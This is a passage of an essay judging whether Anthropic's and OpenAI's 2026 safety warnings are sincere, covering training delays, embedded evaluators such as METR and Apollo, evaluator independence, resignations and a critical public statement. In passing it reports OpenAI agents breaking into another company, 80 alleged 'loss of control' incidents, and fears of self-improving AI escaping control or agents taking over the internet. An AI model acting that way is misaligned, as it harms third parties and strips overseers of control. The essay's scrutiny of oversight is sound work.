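Anthropic had already changed a smaller commitment. In 2023 it promised to define its ASL-4 safety level before training a model that needed ASL-3, the level below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found in May 2025 that the company had released its first ASL-3 model, Claude Opus 4, without the promised detailed warning-sign tests for ASL-4. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that it had revised the system in October 2024, and that its current policy did define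 ASL-4 capability thresholds.

Other companies can change their thresholds too. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to let the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The revision openly applies the premise that AI companies are in a race, but it also means that one careless company could lead the others to lower their standards.

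### What Anthropic says it gave up

In the autumn of 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, listed nine things that made him doubt Anthropic's priorities. They included $500 billion of deals for computing power, Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment, and a draft bill it had shared with Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. Mowshowitz reproduces Amodei's reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei called the computing deals ordinary business, said dropping the pause commitment had given Anthropic necessary flexibility, and accepted that the company could have handled the draft bill better. He then listed decisions that he said had been very costly to Anthropic.

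| Decision | Cost, by Amodei's account | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping Mythos-class models from general release until June | A large part of a lead of several months | Fear of blame if criminals used them |
| Strict filters on biology questions | Biomedical customers, whom rivals court with looser filters | Fear of scandal if someone used Claude to make a weapon |
| Refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control | Short-term revenue | Goodwill in Washington |
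| Supporting export controls | Trouble with industry partners on which it depends | Weaker Chinese competitors |
| Supporting California's SB 53 | Political risk | Rivals would have to match its existing practice |

The biology filters are probably the best evidence that Anthropic is sincere. Anthropic pays for them every day, and fear of blame doesn't fully explain why, since its competitors chose looser filters despite facing much the same risk of scandal. But the filters mainly show that Anthropic believes people might use AI to make biological weapons. They are much weaker evidence that its leaders expect to lose control of AI.

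Anthropic's dispute with the US government is limited as evidence in the same way. The White House demanded that the company remove some restrictions on how the Department of Defence uses its models, and the two sides were still in court in November, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). Anthropic took a serious risk by refusing, so it is probably willing to defend limits on military use, but its refusal doesn't show whether it would stop training a profitable model.

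Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions came at substantial cost but thinks that other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. The draft bill is harder to reconcile with the law that Amodei proposed in November, which would let states go further. He may have changed his mind after the criticism. But a bill that a company gives to legislators is usually better evidence of what the company wants than an essay is, because legislators might pass the bill.

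### Two share offerings

Altman said on 12 September, the day of Amodei's first essay on pacing, that OpenAI would postpone its share offering. TheWrap reported that he told *Fortune* it was "an ill-advised moment to go public", given everything happening in safety. The delay would be strong evidence of sincere concern if OpenAI had badly needed the money, but Altman also said the company felt no pressure to sell shares.

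There are other good explanations. The American Conservative suggests that OpenAI's growing losses played a part. OpenAI's agents had also broken into another company that summer, and investors would have asked about it. Postponing a sale because buyers are nervous is normal business, so the decision is weak evidence that Altman fears his own models. The postponement didn't slow their development either.

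Anthropic filed confidentially for a public offering on 1 June, called for an option to pause a few days later, and released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, according to The Next Web's timeline. Its shares began trading on 19 November. Selling shares was consistent with Amodei's strategy, because he thinks a careful company has more influence at the frontier and staying there is expensive. The sale also gave Anthropic public shareholders, who may object if it slows down.

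Anthropic has some protection against such pressure. It is a public benefit corporation, so its board has to balance profit against a public mission, and an independent trust can elect most of the directors even after the offering, according to Exame. This arrangement makes a costly delay easier but doesn't require one.

The offering also made Anthropic's warnings weaker evidence of sincerity. The analyst Carolina Milanesi told TheWrap, "The lab that sells itself on safety has to say something." TheWrap also reported her view that investors in the offering were paying for Anthropic's credibility on safety. A company in that position would want to sound cautious whatever it believed. When the Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) asked about the companies' motives, Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI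 pointed to its recent pause in training.

Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's filing for investors describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next, potentially giving the company a competitive advantage. American law penalises misleading statements in such filings, so a company has less freedom to exaggerate there than in an essay. Amodei could honestly tell investors that the process is valuable and the public that it is dangerous, but Anthropic would then have a strong commercial reason to continue the process that worries him most.

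### The six-week delay

Gupta reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November until at least January. It wanted time to improve alignment and to secure the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

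If Anthropic were three months ahead, the six-week postponement would equal half its lead. But Lifland estimates that it would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Better security also protects Anthropic's most valuable property, so a company that cared only about profit might have accepted some delay to get it.

The strength of a signal depends on what the company expected to lose when it made the decision. Anthropic's shares rose on the day of the announcement, but the company couldn't have been sure beforehand that investors would take the news well, so delaying was still a risk.

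Anthropic's 14-day wait between models is less persuasive because it is much shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to require. He presents it as an experiment and a small first step. It may be useful as a trial, but it doesn't yet show that Anthropic would accept the longer wait while its rivals had none.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei and Altman both promised in September to admit embedded evaluators. A company risks little by making such a promise unless the evaluators can find and publish something embarrassing. Three days before Amodei made his promise, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute.

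Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". But as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators might reveal trade secrets or take them to rivals. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

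By 15 October Anthropic had agreed to better terms with METR. Six METR employees got office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access still need the company's approval to publish.

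OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. On 16 November it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

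Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that if an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. Mowshowitz welcomes the voluntary programme but thinks it falls short of what Altman promised.

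OpenAI had other reasons to give outside evaluators access. It had promised outside assessment under the White House Accord, and California sued it the same week over what the state's attorney general called 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

METR's reports are a better test of these arrangements than the contracts are. In May, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered four companies and stated that, except where noted, they had removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR later investigated Anthropic and criticised the company's public risk report, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Companies probably find it easier to be open about a model's faults than about how they build models so quickly, and Amodei most wants outsiders to verify the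 speed of self-improvement.

### Whether METR is independent

The American Conservative says METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister.

METR's own site doesn't confirm the claim. It names more than a dozen donors, and neither Open Philanthropy nor Coefficient Giving is among them, but the list isn't complete. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of frontier companies. It does use "significant free tokens" from the companies, meaning free use of models they normally charge for.

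There may be an indirect link. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, traces $10 million of METR's recent funding to a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that Coefficient Giving had funded. METR raised $71 million in six months, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). If that total included the RAND money, it was about a seventh. An older METR page, *Holden Karnofsky*, also listed Karnofsky as an unpaid adviser and disclosed his marriage.

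Personal ties may matter more than money. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would disqualify METR. METR has about 35 employees, far fewer than Anthropic, which can end the arrangement at any time.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) finds similar connections across the field. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move among all three. He asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded the groups that inspected oil companies. The evaluators have a written standard for independence, but in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he argues that it overlooks pending job offers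 and can't stop a company from using future access as leverage.

Free tokens and friends at Anthropic give METR a reason to go easy on the company, while donors who fear AI give it a reason to find danger. METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report is good evidence that it isn't simply protecting the company. METR is less useful for judging whether the whole field exaggerates the danger, because its staff, many of its donors and Anthropic's leaders already worry about AI. An evaluator who started out sceptical and became alarmed would be more convincing on that question.

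Paying evaluators creates a different problem. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly, as in established industries. Payment lets them hire more people but also gives them a reason to please the company they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in that company or depend on it financially. Anthropic is paying one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative. That works out to about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue each year, so the firm could survive losing the contract, but its executives would presumably rather keep it.

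### People who left

Jacob Coxon, an engineer at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 with a post on X calling for a pause. He warned that people building AI knew it "could kill us all" within the decade. He left one of the world's most valuable start-ups two months before its share offering, but employees who leave usually keep the shares they have already earned, so he may have lost much less than the timing suggests. Anthropic's chief executive opposes a pause, so Coxon wasn't repeating the company's message.

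Hours later another Anthropic employee agreed with Coxon and put the chance of such an outcome above 10%, TheWrap reports. That employee hadn't resigned and so gave up less than Coxon did, though criticising an employer's product in public always carries some risk.

Engineers like Coxon are more useful witnesses than most public figures, because they have worked with the models. But people who resign in alarm get more attention than those who stay because they aren't worried, or who leave for an ordinary job. Anthropic employs thousands of people, and a few frightening posts don't show what most of them think. A company can also benefit from a resignation. According to the Associated Press, Anthropic and OpenAI saw Coxon's post as an opportunity to draw attention to their safety work.

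### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The same nonprofit had organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk, which Amodei signed. It now accused Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. Signers included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

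Some of the signers had interests too. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which hosts open models that compete with Claude, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI. Guillaume Verdon wants AI to advance faster. Nearly all of the signers had little to lose by signing. But dismissing the statement for these reasons would be the motive fallacy again, and people can check its main charges without trusting anyone who signed it.

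Anthropic did drop its unilateral commitment to pause, and it does tell investors that Claude's work on future models is an advantage. The Center for AI Safety's claim that Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York is more disputed. Amodei says that Anthropic argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than California passed. Both accounts could be accurate, since a company can ask for changes that weaken one bill and strengthen another.

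The statement isn't a technical test of Anthropic's models, as Exame points out. It also isn't evidence against Anthropic's warnings. Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute and signed the statement, takes the danger seriously and attacks Anthropic for adding to it. If Tegmark is right, Amodei is behaving recklessly but is also correct to warn about the danger.

Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National's request for comment. Amodei gave something like an answer on 30 November, when he wrote that he believed it was possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find out if he were wrong.

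### What to look for next time

It helps to check first whether a company has already given something up to be cautious or has only promised to. Anthropic says it will extend its training delay beyond January if it isn't satisfied with its progress. If OpenAI or Google had just released a better model, an extension would be a much stronger signal than the first six weeks, because Anthropic would know what it was losing. If training starts on time, Anthropic could still support its account by showing what it improved and how it decided the work was finished.

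Apollo's reports on OpenAI will show whether the company refused to confirm anything its employees said. In METR's reports, the explanation of what Anthropic removed may be as informative as the findings. A short list of redactions that METR accepts would be reassuring, but a favourable conclusion would not be if most of the evidence were missing.

Companies' private lobbying will be easier to compare with their essays once Congress has a bill to amend. Supporting "regulation" in general commits a company to nothing, so a company is more convincing if it supports a specific clause that would delay its own next model and keeps supporting it after its rivals object.

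Dated predictions are the most useful part of any warning, because readers can use them to check both whether the warning is true and whether the speaker means it. Amodei warned in September that AI agents might become able to take over the internet within six to twelve months, so by September 2027 evaluators should be able to say whether any model has come close to that ability, even if no such attack has happened.
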